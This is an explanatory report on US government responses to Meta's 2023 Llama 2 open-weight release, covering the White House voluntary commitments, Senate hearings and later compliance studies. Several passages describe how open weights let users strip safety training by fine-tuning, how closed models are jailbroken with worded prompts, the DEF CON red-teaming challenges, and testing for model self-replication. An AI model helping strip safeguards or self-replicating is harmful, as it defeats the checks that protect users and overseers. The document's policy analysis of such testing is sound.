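# United States government responses to Llama 2 during 2023

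## Llama 2 and the federal government in mid-2023

On 18 July 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, released Llama 2, a large language model. Such models learn from a very large body of text to produce new text. Meta let the public download the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs, and let most businesses use them commercially for free. OpenAI and Google instead kept the weights of their leading models private and offered access to the models over the internet.

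How the United States government responded to Meta's release of Llama 2's weights, and whether any of its measures bound the company, depends partly on what each measure was aimed at. Some officials responded to Llama 2 by name. Others had in mind LLaMA, the research model that Meta announced in February 2023 and whose weights leaked within days. The broadest documents concerned openly released models in general. Despite the nearly identical names, a complaint about LLaMA is not evidence of a policy on Llama 2.

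### Model weights and the term "open source"

A language model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate an output from an input, such as a user's question. During training, the developer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), is the fullest official account of the consequences of publishing weights.

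A developer that keeps its model's weights private gives customers access through a website or a programming interface, so it can monitor their use, refuse requests and close accounts. It loses that control when it publishes the weights, because anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines. They can also train it further on new data for a small fraction of the cost of building a model from scratch. This can remove the safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Users of closed models get around safeguards too, often with cleverly worded prompts, but NTIA judged that far fewer safeguards hold for open-weight models, whose weights the public can download.

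The developer also cannot take the weights back. It can delete the file from its own site and ask hosting services to do the same, but people who already have a copy can pass it on. LLaMA's weights spread over BitTorrent, which lets users' computers exchange files directly, with no central server to shut down. Takedown requests work somewhat better against very large models, whose users tend to rent space in commercial data centres. For a government, this mainly means that a rule about releasing weights has to apply before the release, because the developer has little control afterwards.

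Officials in 2023 usually said "open source" rather than "open weights". Meta did too, presenting Llama 2 as "the next generation of our open source large language model" (Meta, 2023). The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, rejected that description in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*. An open source licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of use, and Meta's terms did both.

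Politicians in Washington used the term "open source" even more loosely. In June 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote of "open source AI models like LLaMA" in a letter published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). Meta had offered LLaMA only to approved researchers, and the public got it through a leak. The senators evidently meant any model whose weights anyone could get, even through a leak. As late as February 2024, the Commerce Department conceded in the Federal Register (2024) that "openness" and "wide availability" had no agreed definition. By July 2024, NTIA (2024) was using "open-weight", which describes Llama 2 accurately.

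### What Meta released

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Meta's own researchers, describes models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (a parameter is roughly one weight). Meta released three of them but delayed the 34-billion-parameter model because it had not had time for enough red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully or fail. No federal rule required the delay.

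Meta trained each Llama 2 model on about 2 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, is six operations per parameter per token. By this estimate, training the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, took 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The October 2023 executive order later used training compute to set a reporting threshold.

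Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter model came close to OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 in general knowledge but fell well behind both GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4 in programming. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many academic subjects, it scored 68.9, against 70.0 for GPT-3.5 and 86.4 for GPT-4. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it scored 29.9, against 48.1 for GPT-3.5 and 67.0 for GPT-4.

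Those results give some support to Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, who argued in Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* that Llama 2 was not one of the "frontier models", the most capable systems with potentially dangerous abilities. He went further the next day in The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’*, calling the models Meta was releasing "quite stupid" in many ways and saying that existential warnings concerned systems that did not yet exist. Meta had an obvious interest in that view, and a model weaker than GPT-4 can still be useful for fraud or spam. Axios also reported a more serious worry among government experts, that free and powerful models open to re-engineering could hasten threats such as engineered biological weapons.

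Each size came in two forms. The base model continues whatever text a user gives it. Llama 2-Chat, the version tuned for conversation, has the safeguards, which Meta added in stages:

- Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, together with safe replies, and Meta trained the model on these examples.
- Annotators then compared several of the model's answers and picked the safest. Meta used their choices to train a separate scoring model, whose scores guided further training.
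- Finally, Meta generated answers with an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" placed before the prompt, and trained the model to give similar answers without the instruction.

More than 350 people took part in the red-teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and misinformation. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of prompts that drew a violating answer fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour over several rounds. The teams also checked whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues called the findings "marginal" and wrote that Meta had mitigated them, but gave no figures. Clegg's claim that Llama 2 was safer than any other language model available on the internet is also somewhat weakened by the researchers' warning that the content standards in their safety comparison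 probably favoured Llama 2-Chat.

The safeguards greatly reduced toxic output on at least one measure. On ToxiGen, a test for hateful and toxic language, 24.6 per cent of the 70-billion-parameter base model's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.01 per cent for the chat version. But Meta published both versions. Touvron and colleagues advised developers to add their own protections before deploying a base model, but nothing in the download required them to do so.

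Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* let users copy, alter and redistribute the model free of charge, subject to several limits. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in June 2023, the calendar month before the release, needed a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. A company that passed 700 million users later did not fall under this requirement. Fortune (2023) described the requirement as a move to lock out rivals and mentioned ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The agreement also barred all users from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model.

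The Llama 2 licence agreement included an acceptable use policy that prohibited, among other things, using the model for terrorism, weapons development, malware, disinformation or the operation of critical infrastructure. If a user broke the terms, Meta could end the licence, and the user then had to delete the model. Axios noted at the time of the release that enforcement was the weak point. Meta could not see what people did with copies on their own machines, and it relied in part on an email address to which others could report violations. The agreement was a private contract under California law, so while Meta could act against users, the federal government gained no say over the release.

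### Who could act in Washington

No federal law in July 2023 required a developer to obtain approval before releasing an AI model. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that there was still no federal legislation establishing broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI. General laws, such as those against fraud, did apply to the use of AI, and Meta was already under a consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency.

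A president could move fastest, by issuing an executive order, a written directive that usually instructs federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress, and that a later president can generally revoke it. A president can therefore easily tell the Commerce Department to write a study, but usually needs a statute to impose duties on a private company. The White House could also ask companies for promises without needing legal authority, but those promises did not by themselves have the force of a regulation.

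Congressional committees could hold hearings and write letters. Both put questions and answers on the public record and could embarrass a company. But a senator's letter is a request, and a committee has to issue a subpoena to compel an answer.

A lasting duty, such as having to obtain a licence before releasing weights, required an act of Congress. A bill had to pass both chambers and then be signed by the president or win enough votes to override a veto. In 2023 Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, so any AI statute needed support from both parties.

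### The position before the release

The administration began with the companies behind the best-known AI products. On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google (White House, 2023). President Joe Biden joined briefly to stress that companies must make sure their products are safe before deploying them or making them public. The group discussed transparency about AI systems, ways to test them, and the need to protect them from malicious actors.

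The White House did not invite Meta to the meeting. Mollman's *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited* (2023) reports that an administration official told CNN the White House had wanted the companies then leading in AI, especially in consumer products. Meta did not meet that criterion because it had no chatbot to rival ChatGPT. The criterion was a poor guide to which companies mattered for open weights, since LLaMA had been circulating for about two months and other developers were already building on it. Meta later counted more than 100,000 requests from researchers for access. On 21 July, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) named Meta as one of seven participating companies.

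On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak of LLaMA. The senators, who led the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, asked how Meta had assessed the risks of releasing the model and whether it had changed its policies since. They acknowledged the value of open models for research and competition, but warned that such models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". Six weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 to the general public, this time permitting commercial use.

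### Main events, July 2023 to July 2024

- **18 July 2023:** Meta releases Llama 2.
- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies, including Meta, make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- **25 July 2023:** Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee holds a hearing on the regulation of AI.
- **13 September 2023:** Senators meet technology executives and other invited speakers at a closed forum on AI.
- **September to December 2023:** Senators debate licensing for advanced models, and Meta gives testimony.
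- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI that asks for a study of open weights.
- **26 February 2024:** NTIA opens a public consultation for the study, which draws 332 comments.
- **30 July 2024:** NTIA publishes its report, which recommends that the government monitor open-weight models and does not call for immediate restrictions.

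## The July 2023 White House commitments and model weights

On 21 July 2023, three days after the release of Llama 2, Meta's Nick Clegg joined executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. The seven companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. One was meant to prevent the theft and leaking of model weights, but none limited a company's freedom to publish weights deliberately. The commitments that set duties for particular models did not cover Llama 2, because they applied only to models more powerful than any already released.

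The administration published the commitments in two documents. The full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, is about three pages long and includes the scope clause, which limits the model-specific promises to certain models. In the shorter fact sheet, the White House left out this clause and wrote that the companies would test "their AI systems before their release". *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, an Associated Press report (O'Brien and Miller, 2023), described the commitments in similarly broad terms, as a way to make sure that AI products are safe before companies release them. Anyone who read only the fact sheet and the AP report could reasonably have assumed that Meta had just accepted new duties for the model it had released that week.

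Meta's statement on signing the commitments did not mention model weights. Clegg, quoted in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, called the commitments an "important first step in ensuring responsible guardrails are established for AI" and a model for other governments. He added that technology companies should be transparent about how their systems work and collaborate with government, academia and civil society.

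A White House official told reporters that the commitments would in some cases change what the companies were doing, but Meta saw little need to change. In a statement of its safety policies for the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in October 2023, Meta (2023) described the commitments as reflecting "things that we have been building into our products for years". This was a fair description as far as open weights were concerned, since nothing in the text required Meta to handle a release like Llama 2 differently. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had defended the commitments before the Senate in September.

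### The eight commitments

The scope clause applies "where commitments mention particular models". Five of the eight commitments contain duties tied to particular models, and the other three describe general work on safety and public benefit.

| No. | What the companies promised | Duties tied to models in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red-team models, using both staff and outside experts | Yes |
| 2 | Share information about risks with other companies and governments | No |
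| 3 | Protect proprietary and unreleased model weights | Yes |
| 4 | Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | Yes |
| 5 | Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | Yes |
| 6 | Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and suitable uses | Yes |
| 7 | Prioritise research on risks to society | No |
| 8 | Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer | No |

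Commitments 1, 3 and 6 matter most for open weights. They cover what a company does before a release, how it protects the weights until then, and what it tells the public afterwards. Commitment 5, on audio and visual content, had little bearing on Llama 2, which produces text.

### Testing and reporting

Under commitment 1, a company promised to develop a red-teaming programme for every major public release of a new model within scope, and to draw on independent experts. The programme had to give significant attention to:

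- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model making weapons easier to develop
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including control of physical equipment
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- risks to society, such as bias and discrimination

These are the right topics for any powerful model, but the list omits the risk most particular to open weights, that users will remove a model's safeguards. A company could probably satisfy the commitment by testing a chat model with its safeguards in place, even if, like Meta, it also published a base version without them.

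The text also does not say what a company must do if red-teaming finds a serious problem, so a company could release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to red-team. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, pointed out that the companies had not explained how red-teaming would inform a decision to deploy a model. The text does not require senior managers to see the findings before they approve a release. It also does not specify whether outside experts must test the final version or may test an earlier one that the company then changes.

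Meta was stricter than the commitments in one respect that month, when it held back the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for lack of red-teaming. It made that decision before signing the commitments, which would not have required it to hold back a similarly capable model in the future.

Commitment 6 required a public report for each significant new release within scope. The report had to cover the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could leave out details of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

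Meta had already produced much of this for Llama 2. Its research paper covered the benchmarks and safety tests, and a model card, a short technical summary, described the intended uses. The company also published a guide for developers on adding protections to their own products. Such documents help careful developers, but they do little to stop a user who wants to misuse the model, because that user can download the weights however thorough the report is.

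Releasing a model's weights also reduces the benefit of finding flaws later. The White House said in its fact sheet that problems may persist after release and that good reporting channels allow companies to fix them quickly. A company can do this when the model runs on its own servers, because one correction reaches every user. For Llama 2, Meta opened separate channels for reporting risky outputs, security bugs and breaches of the licence. It could use those reports to improve its next model or publish a corrected version, but it could not fix the copies people had already downloaded.

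### Protecting weights before release

Commitment 3 is the only one of the eight about model weights. Companies promised to invest in safeguards "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" and to treat the unreleased weights of models in scope as core intellectual property. In practice this meant three duties, and a deliberate public release ends each of them:

- **Limited access.** Only people whose jobs require the weights may have them. Once a company offers the weights for download, anyone who accepts its terms can have them.
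- **An insider-threat programme.** The company must watch for employees or contractors who might steal or leak the weights, with protections as strong as those for its most valuable trade secrets. An insider has nothing left to leak once the file is public.
- **Secure storage.** The company must store and work with the weights in a suitably secure environment, to reduce "the risk of unsanctioned release". A release that the company itself has approved is a sanctioned one.

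The duties still matter until release. A company that plans to publish a model in six months has good reason to protect it until then, if only because it may discover a danger and decide not to publish. But the commitment does not address whether to publish.

The focus on theft matched the government's worries at the time. Ee and O'Brien mention warnings from Paul Nakasone, the head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, that adversaries such as China might try to steal models from leading American companies. Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, said the government had already briefed those companies on cybersecurity. A foreign intelligence service had no need to steal Llama 2, because Meta had made its weights available for download.

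The leak of the earlier LLaMA is closer to the problem that commitment 3 addresses, but the duties fit that case imperfectly too. Meta had chosen to give copies to many researchers outside the company, not just to staff whose jobs required access, and the leak happened months before Meta signed the commitments.

The fact sheet contains a broader sentence about weights that does not appear in the full text. The White House wrote that the companies agreed it was vital for weights to be "released only when intended and when security risks are considered". This at least acknowledges that a company might release weights on purpose.

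Llama 2 met the first condition because Meta had planned the release. The second is harder to apply because the White House did not specify who should consider the risks, what evidence they should use or how serious a risk would have to be to stop a release. After its red-teaming and weapons tests, Meta could fairly claim to have considered the risks, though an outside expert might have weighed them differently. Under the commitment, a company should give the risks some thought before releasing open weights, but it decides for itself whether to release them.

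Ee and O'Brien noted that the commitments give no details on how companies should decide whether to release weights intentionally, which they regarded as one of the announcement's most notable omissions. They linked it to a disagreement among the signatories. Meta had published some of its most advanced models, while most of the other companies were reluctant to publish theirs and sometimes cited the danger of misuse. Each side also had a commercial interest in its position. Meta had launched Llama 2 three days earlier and would probably not have signed a commitment strict enough to rule out such a release.

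### Why the July text did not cover Llama 2

The July scope clause limits the model-specific duties to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It describes these as more powerful than "any currently released models", including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, but it names no Meta model.

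The dates alone are enough to exclude Llama 2. It was already a released model on 21 July, and no model can be more powerful than a group that includes itself. The result would have been the same if Meta had waited a week. In the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues compared the 70-billion-parameter base model, the strongest they released, with several closed models. These are its scores against GPT-4 and the large version of PaLM 2, where the paper gives them:

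| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of academic subjects | 68.9 | 86.4 | 78.3 |
| GSM8K | School-level maths word problems | 56.8 | 92.0 | 80.7 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 29.9 | 67.0 | – |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied difficult tasks | 51.2 | – | 65.7 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge questions | 85.0 | – | 86.1 |
| Natural Questions | Questions people typed into a search engine | 33.0 | – | 37.5 |

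Llama 2 came close to PaLM 2 on trivia but trailed GPT-4 by 35 points in maths and 37 in programming. The commitments covered only models that beat every released model, so trailing GPT-4 was enough to exclude Llama 2. Meta took the GPT-4 scores from OpenAI instead of running the tests itself. Small differences in method can shift such results by a few points, but they could hardly explain gaps this large.

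The White House did not define "overall more powerful" or name a test for it. This makes no difference for Llama 2, which scored below GPT-4 in every comparison between the two in the table, but it would matter for a model that scored higher than GPT-4 at programming and lower at maths.

Human evaluations also do not show that the July 2023 commitments covered Llama 2. "Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" reported that people rated Llama 2-Chat about as highly as some closed models, but the commitments apply only to models that are better than all of them.

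Commitment 3 did not require Meta to protect the weights of the held-back 34-billion-parameter model. On 21 July those weights were proprietary and unreleased, matching the description in the commitment's heading. But the model was out of scope because it scored 62.6 on MMLU, below the 68.9 of the larger model that Meta had already released.

The clause also does not say what date "current" refers to. If it means July 2023, every later model stronger than GPT-4 and the other named models would be covered. If it means the date of each new release, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader could publish increasingly capable weights without ever being covered. The list of named models makes July 2023 the somewhat more natural reading, but the text does not settle the question. Senator Mark Warner soon objected that the scope was too narrow.

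### The September rewording

Seven weeks later, on 12 September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced "a second round" of commitments from Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The accompanying text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, kept commitment 3 word for word but changed the scope clause. The model-specific duties now applied to any model that surpassed the best one "the company making the commitment" had built so far.

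The new clause compares a company's next model with its own best one, so GPT-4 is the benchmark only for OpenAI. The White House probably made the change because several of the new signatories were unlikely to build anything stronger than GPT-4 soon, and the July clause would have left them with few duties.

If the September wording had been in force when Llama 2 was released, it would have covered the largest Llama 2 model, assuming Meta had no stronger unreleased model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 beat Meta's best previous public model, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, in all eight areas that Touvron and colleagues reported. For example, it scored 68.9 against 63.4 on MMLU, and 37.5 against 30.7 on an average of two programming tests. Meta would have been committed to red-teaming the model on all the listed topics and publishing a full report, but it could still have published the weights.

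The two smaller models that Meta released would have stayed out of scope, because both scored below the largest LLaMA in every area. This is an odd result for a policy on misuse, because smaller models need less computing power and more people can therefore run and modify them.

By 12 September, however, Llama 2 was Meta's most advanced public model, and the new clause could apply only to a better model. Neither version of the commitments therefore covered Llama 2 when the White House announced that version.

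It is unclear whether the September wording ever bound Meta. The text names no signatories and includes no statement that it replaces the July version. The description of September as a "second round" from eight companies suggests a separate set of promises, and "the company making the commitment" most naturally refers to whoever signed that text. Meta's October statement weakly supports this reading. In it, Meta wrote that it had signed up in July and promised to protect the unreleased weights of "frontier AI systems as defined in the White House Commitments". The idea of an industry frontier appears in the July scope clause but not in the September one.

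By contrast, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House had "modified the scope of the commitments" in September, and they treated all the signatories as a single group. But their paper is weak evidence on this point because it attributes the list of named models to the September text, when the list appears only in the July one. The simplest reading is that each company promised what it had signed, which for Meta was the July text.

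If Meta's next Llama model were clearly better than Llama 2 but no better than GPT-4, the July wording would not commit Meta to red-teaming it or publishing a report on it, while the September wording would commit Meta to both. The September text covered more models but gave companies more room to decide how much testing each one needed. In it, the White House added that duties depended on a company's role and on each system's capabilities, and that red-teaming should cover the listed risks only where they were relevant to the model.

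### Legal force and oversight

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. The White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding rules and wrote that managing AI's risks would require new laws and enforcement.

In *Biden administration secures commitment of leading AI developers*, Allen & Overy lawyers Orzechowski, Wray and Shao (2023) saw little prospect of anyone enforcing the commitments directly, because they were broadly worded and were neither a statute nor a regulation. They thought indirect enforcement might be possible under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The commission has used Section 5 against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and a company that publicly promised to test its models and then did not might face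 a similar case.

The Federal Trade Commission could not have brought a deception case over the release of Llama 2, because such a case requires a broken promise and the scope clause meant that Meta had made no testing or reporting promise about that model. A later Meta model might have come within scope, but the commission would still have had to show what the vague wording required.

The commitments also had little oversight. O'Brien and Miller noted that some called for outside scrutiny without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. James Steyer, who runs the non-profit Common Sense Media, told them that many technology companies had a history of not keeping voluntary pledges. The government did not ask for progress reports, and researchers who later checked whether the companies had kept their commitments had to rely on public documents.

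### The DEF CON exercise

Soon after the commitments, on the weekend of 12 August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas, tried to make language models misbehave in a public test backed by the White House. The administration had announced the event in May, before Meta released Llama 2. Alan Mislove, an official at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, explained in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) that the office gave the organisers technical advice on designing the challenge. He connected the event with the companies' promise of testing by independent experts.

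*DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023) reports that each of the event's 2,244 participants had 50 minutes with a model that the organisers assigned at random. Together they sent 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations. The 21 challenges included getting a model to reveal credit card details, make discriminatory statements, explain how to stalk someone or invent facts about a politician. Eight developers supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI.

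Neither Mislove nor Crouse identified the model that Meta supplied, but it was very probably Llama 2. Meta wrote in its October statement that its red-teaming for Llama 2 had included external work, and in the next sentence that it had submitted "our model" to DEF CON. Meta put the number of hackers at more than 2,500, somewhat more than Crouse reported.

The White House had described pre-release testing in the fact sheet, but the exercise took place more than three weeks after Meta had published the weights, so it could not have influenced the decision to release them. The organisers planned to share data from the exercise with the companies so that the companies could improve their models. For Llama 2, the data could help improve only future versions and the copies that Meta controlled.

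The format also suited closed models better than open ones. Participants typed messages into supervised laptops to try to get past a model's safeguards, which is how people usually attack a closed model. With their own copy of Llama 2, they could have retrained it to remove the safeguards or used the base version. The 50-minute conversations did not test either approach.

### Evidence on Meta's later conduct

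Under Commitment 2, each company agreed to establish or join a forum for sharing information and standards on safety. On 26 July 2023, five days after the White House meeting, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of the most advanced models. Ee and O'Brien noted at the time that three of the seven signatories (Meta, Amazon and Inflection) were not founding members. Meta and Amazon joined in May 2024.

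Meta argued that its openness was a form of information sharing. Its October statement cited commitment 2 and listed the documents it had published with Llama 2, including the research paper, the model card and the licence. Wang and colleagues did not accept this argument. They gave credit for sharing information with other companies only where it went beyond what was already public, and Meta earned that credit through its membership of the forum. Publishing a paper does inform other companies, but a company that discovers a new way around a model's safeguards may want to warn its competitors privately before criminals learn of it.

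Wang and colleagues' paper, published in August 2025, is the most detailed assessment of whether the companies kept their promises. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on an excerpt from the White House text, and applied them to 16 companies, including Apple, the last to sign, in July 2024. A company received one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero if they did not. The researchers used evidence up to the end of 2024.

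Two team members scored each case independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest. The scorers disagreed partly because the commitments were often unclear about what would count as fulfilling them.

Meta scored 66.7 per cent, or 20 of the 30 points. This put it level with Amazon and above the average of about 53 per cent, but well behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which each scored 83.3 per cent. On the three commitments most relevant to open weights its results were mixed:

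| Commitment | Meta | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (1) | 67% | 35% |
| Weight security (3) | 0% | 17% |
| Public reporting (6) | 71% | 64% |

For indicators that concerned a specific model, Wang and colleagues assessed each company's flagship at the end of 2024. Meta's was Llama 3.3, so these scores do not assess Llama 2. Meta lost a point on red-teaming because Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or for the effects of connecting models to tools. They also found that the Llama 3.3 model card gave no results from adversarial testing and did not cover risks such as bias, which counted under reporting. The Llama 2 paper had included some results from red-teaming and from tests for hateful language, although the commitments did not apply to Llama 2.

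Meta's zero for weight security means that the researchers found no public document showing that it carried out the three duties. The score does not show that Meta left its unreleased weights unprotected, because only commitment 6 required companies to publish anything about their models, and companies have sensible reasons not to describe their defences in detail. Ten other companies also received zero on this commitment, and no company received full marks.

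The score may also have been somewhat harsh. Wang and colleagues relied on Meta's October 2023 statement and concluded that the company had announced an intention to detect insider threats without showing that it had done so. The passage on frontier models does use the future tense, but in the same section Meta wrote, in the present tense, that its computing environments were physically secured and "supported by a variety of insider threat detection programs". A strict scorer could reasonably reject this general assertion because Meta offered no proof, but it is more than a statement of intent.

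The second reason is that Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.3 by the end of 2024, so it no longer had to keep them secret. On watermarking, Wang and colleagues gave full marks by default to companies whose flagship models did not produce audio or images, but they made no similar allowance on security for companies whose flagship weights were already public. The commitment still had some relevance, because Meta had to protect the weights before releasing them, but a security score for a model that anyone can download is hard to compare with one for a closed model.

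Heikkilä had earlier reached broadly similar conclusions about the companies as a group in an article for MIT Technology Review, which Wang and colleagues describe. Six of the seven original signatories answered questions for the article, written on the first anniversary of the commitments. Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting.

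Meta has since adopted a policy for deciding whether to release a model, a question the 2023 commitments avoided. In version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta explains that its risk assessment considers whether the planned release is internal, limited or full, and that this shapes its testing before release. The framework classifies models as moderate, high or critical risk. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, interprets the framework as mostly meaning that Meta would not publish the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, and would protect any online version against attempts to bypass its safeguards.

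That comes much closer to a rule on open weights than anything Meta signed at the White House. But Meta set the rule itself, and according to the LessWrong analysis, the company could easily avoid ever having to stop development by defining a model's planned use narrowly, or by pointing to drastic safeguards that would make the model safe but much less useful.

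## The July Senate hearing and Senator Warner's letters

Senators addressed open models twice within a week of Llama 2's release. On 24 July 2023 Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked President Biden to extend the new voluntary commitments beyond the most advanced models. The next day Blumenthal and Hawley's Judiciary subcommittee heard three AI experts warn against releasing powerful models that nobody could take back. In August Warner wrote to Meta and 12 other companies. Blumenthal referred to Llama 2 once, as the "second version" of LLaMA, and Warner did not mention it. Neither the hearing nor the letters required Meta to do anything.

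### The hearing of 25 July

Blumenthal said he wanted to use the hearing to write "real laws, enforceable laws". He praised the White House for obtaining the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists three witnesses: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on the methods behind modern AI. All three had signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. No witness represented Meta or any other developer of open models, and Anthropic was a competitor of Meta that kept its own models closed. Oremus and Nix (2023), in *Meta has its own ideas about AI regulation*, noted that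 Meta had also been absent in May, when the committee heard from OpenAI and IBM.

Bengio brought up open weights early, in reply to a question about threats to the 2024 election. He said that training a large model from scratch cost about $100 million, but that anyone could take a published model and very cheaply tune it for a task such as trolling. Watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI output, would not fully solve the problem, because some people running their own copies would ignore the law.

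Bengio at first said he did not know how to fix this. When Blumenthal invited suggestions, Bengio proposed that companies "avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". He thought the government could achieve this because very few companies, including the seven that had just signed the White House commitments, could train such models.

Taken literally, that would have ruled out Llama 2, which one of the seven had published a week earlier. But the proposal in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) was narrower. It would limit access to advanced models to licensed people and organisations, and only "beyond a critical threshold of competency". Bengio did not say where the threshold lay, so it is unclear whether Llama 2 would have crossed it.

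### Blumenthal's question about Meta

Blumenthal returned to open models near the end of the hearing. He called open source "an extraordinary resource" but said people had already abused it. One group had made a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, to produce sexual material depicting people without their consent.

He then recalled the letter that he and Hawley had sent Meta in June about LLaMA. He said Meta had released the first version "with not much consideration of risk". The second version "had more documentation of its safety work", he said, but Meta's business decisions seemed to have been driving its agenda. He asked the witnesses to comment on this.

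LLaMA was the only Meta model anyone named in this exchange. The "second version" can only be Llama 2, so the remark counts as a response to it, though a slight one. Blumenthal acknowledged that Meta had improved its documentation, and he questioned the company's motives, but he did not complain about anything Llama 2 could do. A summary from his office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*, presents the exchange as a discussion of open source models in general, and the witnesses treated it that way too. Bengio mentioned Meta once, as one of the companies releasing open models, and none of the three witnesses addressed its motives.

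### Amodei on losing control

Amodei argued that once a company publishes its model, the company can no longer monitor or alter it, or revoke a user's access. "It's entirely out of your hands," he said. Blumenthal and Hawley had similarly written in their June letter, published by the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, that developers could update and control centralised models more effectively.

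However, Amodei called the risks of existing open models "relatively limited" and said that, on a narrow view, he was not sure he had an objection to them. Blumenthal had mentioned the second version of LLaMA minutes before, so Amodei very probably meant to include it.

He was concerned about later models. He expected that within two or three years the most advanced systems could help people carry out biological attacks, and he thought open models were "going down a very dangerous path" as they grew. He also disliked the term "open source" for these releases. He said it suggested small developers improving each other's work, whereas the companies releasing the largest models spent tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars on training. He wanted Congress to consider those companies' obligations separately, and to challenge advocates of open models to make safeguards harder to remove.

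Amodei's main remedy, proposed in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), was a law requiring new models to pass safety tests before release to the public or to customers. He told the senators that the tests would probably pass at least one model that later proved unsafe, and that the authorities would then need a way to recall or modify it. They could not do this once the model's weights were published, which is a good reason to test a model more strictly if its developer plans to publish it.

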